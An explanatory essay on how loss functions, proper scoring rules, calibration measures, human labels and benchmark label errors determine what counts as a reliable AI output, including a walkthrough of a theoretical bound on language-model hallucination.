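# How training objectives and evaluation criteria define a reliable AI output

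## What it means for an AI output to be reliable

The reliability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how dependably it gives acceptable outputs for a stated task, under stated conditions and by a stated criterion of "acceptable". An output may be a label on an email, a probability of rain, a page of text, or a series of actions that a software agent takes for someone. Someone has to define success before anyone can count how often outputs succeed. People do this at several points between the start of training and everyday use, and different people may do it each time.

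### From training to use

In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan use a spam filter to introduce the statistical theory behind such systems. The developer gathers N emails and labels each one "spam" or "not spam". This gives the pairs (X₁, Y₁) to (X_N, Y_N), where X is a message's text and metadata and Y is its label. The theory treats the pairs as random draws from a probability distribution P, which one can picture as all the mail the filter might receive. The developer wants a function f that assigns a label to any message, and the accuracy of f is the probability that f(X) = Y for a new pair drawn from P.

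That formula compares the filter's answer only with a label, which is the answer that people have attached to an example and treat as correct. Labellers will probably all agree about a forged bank notice, but they may disagree about a shop's newsletter that the recipient signed up for three years ago and no longer reads. If they label such newsletters as spam, a filter that delivers them is less accurate by definition.

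Training searches a large family of possible functions for one that makes a number called the loss small. For a spam filter, a loss function computes this number from the filter's output and the email's label. The simplest loss function adds one point for every wrong answer. A developer who would rather read ten junk messages than lose one invoice can instead assign ten points to a genuine message in the spam folder and one point to spam in the inbox. Training on the same emails and labels may then produce a different filter. Many makers of language models add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which training raises a number called the reward instead of lowering a loss. The reward comes from a human rater, an automatic test or another model.

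Next the developer has to find out how good the chosen filter is. As Grote and colleagues explain, anyone who uses the same data both to pick a function and to estimate its accuracy will tend to get a flattering estimate. With a rich enough family of functions, the search can fit the accidents of the sample, which is called overfitting. A deep neural network trained on pure noise will fit the noise and then fail on the next sample. The usual remedy is to split the data into a training set and a test set and to keep the test set out of the search altogether. The success rate on the test set is then an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future mail from the same distribution P, and a large error in the estimate becomes less likely as the test set grows. However, the developer can't train on the emails kept for testing. Someone also has to choose which emails go into the test and how to turn the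 answers into a score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with one scoring method, on which many developers compare their systems.

The filter typically gives each message a score, say 0.83, and somebody must set the acceptance threshold, the score at which a message counts as spam. This message would go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5 but stay in the inbox at 0.95. A company may also set a threshold for the filter as a whole, installing it only if it sends fewer than one in a thousand genuine messages to the spam folder. In medicine or the courts, the output leads less directly to action because, as Grote and colleagues point out, a clinician or judge has other evidence and her own judgement to combine with the model's prediction. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for human judgement in choosing both the metrics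 and their "precise threshold values".

### Three traditions

Engineers defined reliability long before anyone needed a definition for AI. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it in its entry *reliability* (2015) as the "ability to perform as required, without failure", for a given time interval and under given conditions. The interval may be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, depending on the item. The conditions include stress, environment and maintenance. A second Electropedia entry defines reliability as a probability, R(t₁, t₂), that the item performs as required from time t₁ to time t₂. If R(0, 1,000 hours) is 0.99 for a pump, the pump has a 99% chance of running for its first 1,000 hours without failure.

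The pump's data sheet defines "as required" as a flow rate at a given pressure. In *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, Lin and Zhang (2025) describe how the required function differs between kinds of AI system. A classifier must give consistent and accurate predictions, while a system that writes text or code must produce outputs that are trustworthy, safe and appropriate to the context. An agent must also plan and pursue goals safely among people and other agents. The definition of reliability still applies to all of these systems, but no instrument can measure whether an output is appropriate as directly as a flow meter measures flow.

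Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accept the engineering definition and argue that a claim of reliability has meaning only together with a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs and tools for which the claim holds) and documented evidence. They list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main obstacles in AI. Under their own definition, a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning is a failure, and it is a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a human. A grader who looked only at final answers would pass the correct answer and might give no credit for the handover.

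Measurement theory, which developed around examinations and psychological tests, defines reliability more narrowly, as the extent to which scores stay consistent when someone repeats the measurement (Lee and Harris, 2025, *Reliability in Educational Measurement*). In classical test theory, a candidate's "true score" is the average over all hypothetical repetitions. The result therefore depends on what counts as a repetition, and Lee and Harris say that there is "no universally correct or optimal definition of replications". Suppose a university wants to know whether its ranking of applicants would hold with other questions on another day. It has to give two versions of the exam on two days and correlate the results. Coefficient alpha, a common statistic that needs only one sitting, leaves out day-to-day variation and will probably overstate the reliability the university wants to measure.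 Anyone who tests a chatbot must also choose what counts as a repetition. They could send one question twenty times in identical words or send twenty paraphrases of it, and the chatbot may look consistent under only one of these procedures.

In the theory of knowledge, a reliable process is one that mostly yields true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it.

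AI researchers have borrowed from all of these without settling on one. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, write that "reliability" has no standardized definition and that its meaning varies between industries. They find the competing definitions fairly similar, except in what "performance" means. Laws, technical standards and customers' requirements can define performance for a machine, but for an AI system it is usually success on a set of tasks that someone has selected.

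International standards define reliability differently. NIST uses the engineering definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723. A draft from the BIS, India's standards body, quotes ISO/IEC 22989, which defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results" without specifying a time interval or conditions. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, defines reliability by its absence, as the risk of "incorrect, inconsistent, or unreliable outputs" or of performance that drops below an acceptable level. This definition is circular because it includes the word "unreliable". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with twelve metrics across the four.

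### Accuracy, validity, calibration and robustness

A thermometer that always reads two degrees high gives repeatable readings that are all wrong. Metrologists call this repeatability precision. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains their vocabulary, defines *measurement precision* as close agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects, and notes that people sometimes use the term incorrectly to mean accuracy. The standard that NIST quotes defines accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". The second half of that phrase matters for AI because the labels in a test set are values that somebody has accepted as true.

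Lee and Harris note that a constant bias can damage a measurement's validity but does not affect its reliability. A measurement theorist would therefore call a thermometer reliable even if it had a constant error of more than half a degree. An engineer whose specification says "within half a degree" would reject it, since every reading would fail. A nurse who only wants to know whether a patient's temperature has risen since the morning could still use it. A language model that gives the same wrong date for a battle every time is consistent in the same way, but this consistency is less useful because hardly anyone asks for dates in order to compare them with each other.

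A measurement is valid if it captures what people take it to measure. Even a perfect thermometer is a doubtful measure of infection, because some infections cause no fever and some fevers aren't caused by infection. Grote and colleagues mention a machine learning model that learns to classify diseases from the annotations in the margins of medical images. Its test score can be high, repeatable and correctly computed, and still be a poor measure of its ability to recognize disease. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* accordingly assigns validity of measurement and accuracy of outputs to different audits. In the standards, "validation" means confirming by objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, so a firm can validate a system even if those requirements rest on an invalid measure.

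A system is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. A weather forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning. If it rains on 60 of 200 days, he is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A colleague says 90% on 50 of those days, and it rains on 45 of them. She says 10% on the other 150, and it rains on 15. She is just as well calibrated, but her forecasts help people plan because they distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it isn't.

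A forecaster who gives the average chance of rain, 30%, every day has no sharpness, which is the tendency to predict extreme values, as defined in JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide for people who check forecasts. His forecasts also can't separate wet days from dry ones. Meteorologists would still call these useless forecasts perfectly reliable, because they use "reliability" to mean calibration. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* show how closely the forecast probabilities of an event match its actual chance.

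Grote and colleagues report a definition on which a model is robust if its performance stays relatively stable under reasonable changes in circumstances. Engineering reliability, by contrast, concerns performance under conditions fixed in advance. They note that many early symptoms of COVID-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated, so a program that diagnosed the disease from those symptoms would have become less accurate. Which changes count as reasonable depends on the context, and how large a loss of accuracy is tolerable depends on how serious the errors would be.

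Robustness and capability are separate properties. A system that answers 40% of questions correctly both in the laboratory and in the field has lost no accuracy, while one that falls from 90% to 72% has lost a fifth of its accuracy but is still right far more often. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and that a less capable one can be highly reliable within its operating range.

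### False positives, false negatives and base rates

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a system's errors are false positives or false negatives. A false positive is an output that wrongly identifies a condition as present, such as a genuine email marked as spam, while a false negative misses a condition that is present, such as spam left in the inbox. NIST includes the rates of both among measures of accuracy. Their practical meaning depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases in which the condition is present.

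Suppose, for example, that a filter catches 95% of spam and wrongly flags 2% of genuine mail. In a public mailbox of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, it flags 4,750 spam messages and 100 genuine ones, so about 98% of its flags are correct. The company then moves the same filter to an internal mailbox, where only 1% of 10,000 messages are spam. There it flags 95 spam messages and 198 genuine ones, so about two thirds of its flags are false alarms. Yet its overall accuracy rises from 96.5% to roughly 98%, because it has a lower error rate on genuine mail, which makes up more of the internal mailbox. A program that never flags anything would be more accurate still on the internal mailbox, at 99%.

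Whether the filter is reliable there depends on who is judging it. Someone who goes by accuracy, or who most fears losing a genuine message, will prefer the program that does nothing. Someone who most fears missing a single fraudulent invoice will keep the filter and tolerate the false alarms. They can all accept the same two error rates, which anyone with labelled mail can check, but they disagree about what to count and how much weight to give each mistake. How much does the word "reliable" describe the system, and how much does it describe the criterion people apply to it?

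## Loss functions and the outputs they favour

Two developers with the same data and correct code can get different answers if they choose different loss functions. Suppose a restaurant's last five deliveries took 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60 minutes, and its app has to show one number for the next delivery. The developers know nothing else about the order.

### One forecast from five deliveries

Squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the actual time. Its average over the five deliveries is lowest when the forecast is their mean time, 20 minutes, because the differences then sum to zero. The four short deliveries are each 10 minutes below the forecast and the long one is 40 minutes above it.

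Absolute error is the same difference without the squaring, and it is lowest when the forecast is the median, 10 minutes. Raising the forecast from 10 to 11 would add a minute of error for four deliveries and remove a minute for only one.

Quantile loss penalises underestimates and overestimates at different rates. Suppose four deliveries take 10 minutes and one takes 60, and a single forecast for all five is penalised 9 points per minute of underestimate and 1 point per minute of overestimate. Between 10 and 60, raising the forecast by a minute adds 4 points for the short deliveries and removes 9 for the long one, so the best forecast is 60. In general, penalising underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates makes the 90th percentile the best forecast, because 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

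| Forecast | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Average quantile loss (9 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 500 | **10** | 90 |
| 20 minutes | **400** | 16 | 80 |
| 60 minutes | 2,000 | 40 | **40** |

The manager who plans the drivers' hours needs the 20-minute forecast, because a hundred deliveries like these take about 2,000 minutes in total. A customer who wants to know how long delivery usually takes is better served by 10 minutes, which was exactly right four times out of five. Someone ordering lunch for a meeting that starts on the hour needs the 60-minute forecast. Scoring by exact matches would give the manager's forecast zero, because no delivery took 20 minutes.

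A forecaster who knows more than her rivals can therefore still score worse than they do. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and always forecast the true mean for the day. An "optimist" forecast 5 every day, and a "pessimist" forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist did best when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast.

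She lost because she reported means under loss functions that favour other quantities. When Gneiting let a forecaster with the same knowledge adapt to each loss, that forecaster won or tied every time. For absolute error, multiplying her forecasts by 0.455 turned each mean into a median and lowered the error to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast should either announce the loss in advance or ask for a specific quantity such as the mean. The choice of loss differs a good deal between fields. Of the 63 papers he counted in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that scored forecasts in this way, 58 used squared error. In a 2007 survey of businesses that he cites, 9% of respondents used squared error and 44% used percentage error.

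### Scoring a probability

Many systems output a probability instead of a single number, and a loss for probabilities should give the forecaster no reason to misstate them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters were "playing the system": they found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. The score he proposed for probabilities is still in use. If p is the stated probability of an event, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the Brier score is (p − y)². (His original formula adds the same term for the event's not happening, which doubles the result.)

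The log loss of a forecast p is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.9 has a log loss of about 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't, while its Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.81. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of exactly 1 has a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log loss.

Now suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. Over many such days, the average log loss of a model that always outputs p approaches

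L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p). Setting it to zero gives 0.7(1 − p) = 0.3p, so p = 0.7. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is its only minimum. The expected Brier score is 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², which is also lowest at p = 0.7.

| Stated chance of rain | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
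| 0.51 | 0.685 | 0.246 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | **0.611** | **0.210** | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.30 |

A loss of this kind is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The last column of the table comes from counting errors. The model predicts rain whenever p is above 0.5 and is wrong on the 30% of days that stay dry, so the column is the same for every p from 0.51 to 0.99. A developer who selects models by accuracy alone therefore has no reason to prefer a forecast of 70%, the true probability, to one of 99%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe this "zero-one score" as proper but not strictly proper.

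It's also easy to invent a scoring rule that looks fair but rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster earns points equal to the probability she gave to whatever happened. If an event has a true chance of 0.7 and she announces a probability of p, she expects 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p points, so she does best by announcing 100%. Gneiting and Raftery classify this linear score as improper, despite its "intuitive appeal".

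Strictly proper scoring rules all give the true probability the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different proper rules may still rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. For example, if an event has a true probability of 0.9, an overconfident forecaster who says 0.999 has a better expected Brier score than a timid one who says 0.75 (0.100 against 0.113). The timid forecaster has the better expected log loss (0.40 against 0.69), because log loss heavily penalises a 0.999 forecast on the rare occasions when the event doesn't happen.

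The choice between these rules depends on who will use the forecasts. Someone considering protection against an event will buy it when the event's probability exceeds a cut-off that depends on the cost of protection and the size of the loss. In Gneiting and Raftery's analysis, the Brier score gives equal weight to all such cut-offs, while log loss gives much more weight to those near 0 and 1. Log loss therefore suits users for whom one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, such as the operator of a dam.

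### Expected calibration error

Developers often want to know whether a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They usually measure this with expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each bin, they find the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

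Brier published an early table of this sort for 85 rain forecasts in five bins. When forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. He warned that even good agreement wouldn't show how useful the forecasts were, since that also depends on how often the forecaster gives high or low probabilities. In the previous section, one forecaster announced 30% every day and the other switched between 10% and 90%. Both have an expected calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09 respectively.

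Binning can also hide calibration errors. Suppose a system gives 100 answers with 62% confidence, of which 78 are right, and 100 answers with 78% confidence, of which 62 are right. With five bins, all 200 answers fall between 60% and 80%. Their average confidence is 70%, and 140 of them (70%) are right, so the measured error is zero. With ten bins, the two groups separate and the error is 16 percentage points. The system's confidence is misleading here, because the answers it is more confident in are less often right.

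Using many narrow bins creates the opposite problem. If each bin holds a single answer, the share of right answers in it is either 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated system with confidences close to 70% would then show an error of about 42 percentage points. There is no natural number of bins, so a reported error of 3% means little unless the developer also states how many bins there were and how many answers they held.

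### Predicting the next word

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, also uses log loss. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The sum over a document is −ln of the probability the model gave the whole document. Minimizing this sum is therefore the same as maximum likelihood, the classical method of fitting a distribution to data, as Waghmare and Ziegel note for log loss in general.

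Because log loss is strictly proper, its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text. Suppose that 70% of the sentences in a corpus that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.611 on that word, while a model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an expected loss of 1.389. The second model is more confident in the right answer but has a higher loss, because log loss measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, whether or not it was true.

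Deleting every false sentence from the corpus would fix the Sydney example, but it would not remove all false outputs, according to a proof by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Hallucinations are plausible, confidently stated outputs that are false or unsupported. Some models never hallucinate, such as one that only recites a single true document, but they match the distribution of text very poorly. The proof concerns models that match it well.

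### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues answer this by comparing the task of writing statements with the easier one of judging whether a given statement is valid. They consider a finite set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. The training text contains only valid ones. The model generates each statement x with some probability m(x), and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors.

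Next, imagine a quiz. Half of its items come from the training distribution, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random, with each of the E errors equally likely. Anyone can use the language model to take this quiz by answering "valid" if m(x) is greater than 1/E and "error" otherwise. Call the share of wrong answers e. The theorem is then

error rate ≥ 2e − V/E − δ,

where δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off 1/E and the total probability that such statements have in the training text.

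The proof deals separately with the two ways of failing the quiz. One is to accept an error because it lies above the cut-off. Each such error makes up 1/(2E) of the quiz, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E. These errors therefore contribute at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to e.

Now suppose valid statements below the cut-off make up a share r of the training text. They make up r/2 of the quiz, and the quiz-taker wrongly rejects them all. Because the training text contains no errors, its total share below the cut-off is r, so the model must put a probability of at least r − δ there too. At most V valid statements lie below the cut-off, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/E. The remaining probability, at least r − δ − V/E, must go to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

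Birthdays illustrate the formula. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If someone's birthday is missing from the corpus and cannot be inferred from a pattern, a model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the quiz-taker rejects every date, including the right one, and e is one half. "I don't know" counts as a second valid response, so V/E is 2/364. With δ at zero and a corpus that always gives a date, the bound is about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

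In an earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it was known. Three attempts produced dates in July, June and January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

A model may also have a high e because it cannot represent the pattern, even if no facts are missing. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two before it, so they could not use an opening "She" or "He" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". Kalai and colleagues show that any such model is wrong at least half the time on an even mix of the two sentences, however much text it is trained on.

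### Facts that appear once

Alan Turing devised a method that can be used to estimate how often a model will be asked about people missing from its training data. The the chance that the next observation will be of something new is roughly the share of observations so far that are of things seen only once. For example, if 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthdays appear there exactly once, about 20% of new birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays it doesn't contain.

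A calibrated model gives those people about as much probability as the text does, and nearly all the dates it produces for them are wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts in this case. Their exact theorem is weaker for small samples. With s as the share of once-seen facts and N as the number of training examples, it states that with a probability of at least 99%

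error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For s = 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million.

The argument holds even if a model gets every once-seen fact right. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* covers a model that memorizes every date it has seen, even once, and guesses only for people it has never seen. Its error rate is still close to s, because the number of once-seen facts indicates how many facts are missing from the training data altogether.

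The bound fits some familiar observations. Country capitals appear repeatedly in any large corpus, which puts s near zero, and language models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles fit less well. Published work tends to be mentioned in several places, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. This doesn't contradict a lower bound, but some other cause must be at work, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. They also cite a follow-up experimental study which, by their account, largely corroborates the link between facts seen only once, calibration and hallucination.

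### The assumptions, and models that abstain

Several of the assumptions make the model's task easier. The training text has no errors, each fact can be written in only one way, and users ask about the same mix of people as the text covers. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions do not hold. They also treat every statement as wholly valid or wholly wrong, which suits a date better than a page of legal advice. The result about birthdays also requires the facts to be random and independent. A model that could work out a missing fact from related ones would do better than the bound.

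The argument therefore depends on δ being small, and the choice of loss affects whether it is. If a model gives too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, multiplying all of their probabilities by a number slightly larger than 1 and shrinking the rest to compensate lowers the log loss. The slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier has magnitude δ, so a model that has reached a minimum and is flexible enough to make this adjustment has a δ of zero. Log loss thus pushes a model towards calibration with the text, and a calibrated model must make errors wherever the facts are unlearnable.

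The main objection is that a model can escape the bound by abstaining when it is not confident enough. Kalai and colleagues make this point themselves, against other researchers who have called hallucination inevitable. They describe a system that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the sense of δ, because people don't write "I don't know" nearly that often. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, also rejects the claim of inevitability because models "can abstain when uncertain". The theorem therefore applies to base models, which have been through pretraining only. Kalai and colleagues reprint plots showing that the base model of OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement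 learning.

I think the objection succeeds against any claim that language models must hallucinate, but it leaves the point about the loss intact.

 

Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't solve the problem either, because a model fitted by log loss learns how often writers say "I don't know", and the writer of an obituary usually knows the date of birth. For example, the birthdays of 1,000 people might be missing from the corpus, while the text used to score the model always gives a date. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the calendar has a log loss of ln 365, or about 5.9, per birthday, and gets about 997 of them wrong. A model that always outputs "I don't know" gets none wrong, but its log loss is infinite because it gives no probability to the dates in the text. Pretraining therefore favours the model that guesses. A clerk filling in official forms would want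 the model that abstains, but developers have to train models to abstain after pretraining, and they have less reason to do this if the tests they compete on give no credit for it.

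## Human labels as the standard of correctness

The delivery app in the previous section could check its forecasts against a clock, but many other tasks have no instrument that gives the correct answer. To determine whether a comment is insulting, what a photograph depicts or how far an eye disease has advanced, developers ask people and treat their answers as correct.

### How people make a label

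ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have used since 2012 to compare image classifiers. Each photograph has one label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) explains that this label typically came from the search query used to retrieve the photograph, which often did not match the most prominent object. One photograph of a desk is labelled "computer mouse", although it also shows a keyboard and a mobile phone, and ImageNet has classes for all four objects. A classifier that answers "desk" is wrong according to the original label.

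Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 images in the validation set. The team expected to write the instructions in advance but had to keep revising them. At first they asked annotators to label every visible object. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team then asked for objects that stand out on first viewing. They also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. These questions concern what the classes mean, so more careful annotators could not have settled them.

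According to the new labels, about 12% of the old ones are wrong, a third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show no object from any class. On the images with at least one valid class, relabelling raised the measured accuracy of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a specialised image classifier, stayed at about 91%. The gap between them shrank from 19 points to 14, although neither model changed. Some of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, since an answer now counts as correct if it names any of the labelled objects.

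When several people label the same item, someone also has to choose how to combine their answers. Suppose two doctors see a healthy eye in a photograph and a third sees mild disease. A majority vote makes the label "healthy". Under adjudication, the doctors discuss the case until they agree. The third may point out a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that the others missed, and the label becomes "mild disease". A program that reported mild disease would be counted wrong under majority vote and right under adjudication.

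### Agreement beyond chance

Annotators who agree on 85% of items may sound dependable, but two people who accept nearly everything will agree often even if they never read what they are judging. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same 200 chatbot answers.

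| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana accepts** | 145 | 15 |
| **Ana rejects** | 15 | 25 |

Ana and Ben agree on 170 of 200 answers, or 85%, and each accepts 160, or 80%. If each had accepted 80% at random, they would both have accepted an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both rejected it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.17/0.32, or about 0.53. This means they achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. They agree less often on rejections, with Ben accepting 15 of the 40 answers that Ana rejects.

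Now suppose a developer, using Ana's labels, reports that a model "matches the label" 90% of the time. The model agrees with Ana more often than Ben does, although a program that accepts every answer would already match her labels 80% of the time. The model differs from Ana on 20 answers, and Ben differs from her on 30. Depending on how many of those answers are the same, the model could match Ben on anything from 75% to 95% of all the answers.

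The model's true accuracy is just as uncertain. If every answer really is either acceptable or unacceptable, one of the two annotators is wrong on each of the 30 answers they disagree on. Suppose each makes half of these errors and no others. Ana's labels then contain 15 errors, and a flawless model would match them 92.5% of the time. A model that matches them 90% of the time could be wrong on as few as 5 answers or as many as 35, which puts its true accuracy between 82.5% and 97.5%. The developer can't narrow that range with Ana's labels alone.

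Kappa measures the consistency of labels, not their validity, so two annotators who make the same mistakes have a kappa of 1. Kappa also depends on the base rate. If Ana and Ben each accepted half of the answers and still agreed on 85%, kappa would be 0.70.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used classifiers to flag items whose labels looked improbable, then showed flagged items to five online workers each. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. Estimated error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% for QuickDraw (quick sketches) and averaged at least 3.3%.

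For ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the images. Experts then examined a sample of the images that the method had not flagged and found errors in 16% of them, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. The error rate of a set of labels depends on what counts as an error. Volkov and colleagues, whose figure was 12%, would count the original label as right when a picture fits two labels, and such pictures made up over half of the errors in the experts' sample.

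These errors did not change the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. The rankings reversed only on the images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. On those, NASNet fell from first place by the old labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. This is partly because a model that matches the wrong label on an image cannot also match the right one. But larger models also matched the wrong labels more often, and Northcutt and colleagues suggest that these models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. If the share of mislabelled images rose from about 3% to 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected accuracy. A company that tests models on carelessly labelled data could therefore pick the worse one.

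Label errors matter more as models improve because they make up a growing share of the models' apparent mistakes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined the 1,892 ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Among those with a clear re-annotation result, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 11% were correctly labelled images with a single labelled object in which no classifier named anything actually present. Benchmark builders who look for hard images by collecting those that every model fails will therefore collect many wrong labels unless people check the images afterwards.

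Model failures can also help people find bad labels. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that flags questions whose response statistics fall outside the range expected for valid questions, then sends them to experts for review. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. Using a related method, Land and Bikel found in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) that 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. They also traced errors that developers had copied from older datasets into newer benchmarks.

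### What remains after cleaning

Suppose 5% of a test's questions have wrong answers in the key. A flawless model would score about 95%, but so might a model that gets some of the sound questions wrong and happens to match the key on some of the bad ones. Developers tend to retire a test once scores reach this level and to blame the remaining errors on the labels. To check whether the labels were at fault, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned fifteen of these high-scoring benchmarks, or samples of them. They gave each question to several language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, such as an arithmetic problem that began with ten cattle stalls and later had twenty.

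| Benchmark | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Errors in the benchmarks explained most of the models' apparent mistakes on SVAMP, about half of those on GSM8K and few of those on Winograd. Every model that Vendrow and colleagues tested in January 2025 still failed some easy questions. The best, OpenAI's o1, got 2 of 274 cleaned GSM8K problems wrong. Some failures followed a pattern. Three models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first one more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus, got exactly 737, and rounded up to 738 buses. The cleaning can't catch a bad question if all the models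 give the answer in the key, so some label errors probably remain.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a 2026 study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, examines the same question for much rarer failures. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school problems by changing the names and numbers, so each correct answer could be calculated without a human label. With each answer decided by a majority of 16 attempts, two small models both exceeded 99.9% accuracy on one problem, but one failed 0.025% of the time and the other 0.061%, 2.4 times as often. Failures also clustered, with 82% of one model's failures on another problem involving the fraction 2/7. A clean benchmark of 274 questions could easily miss such failures.

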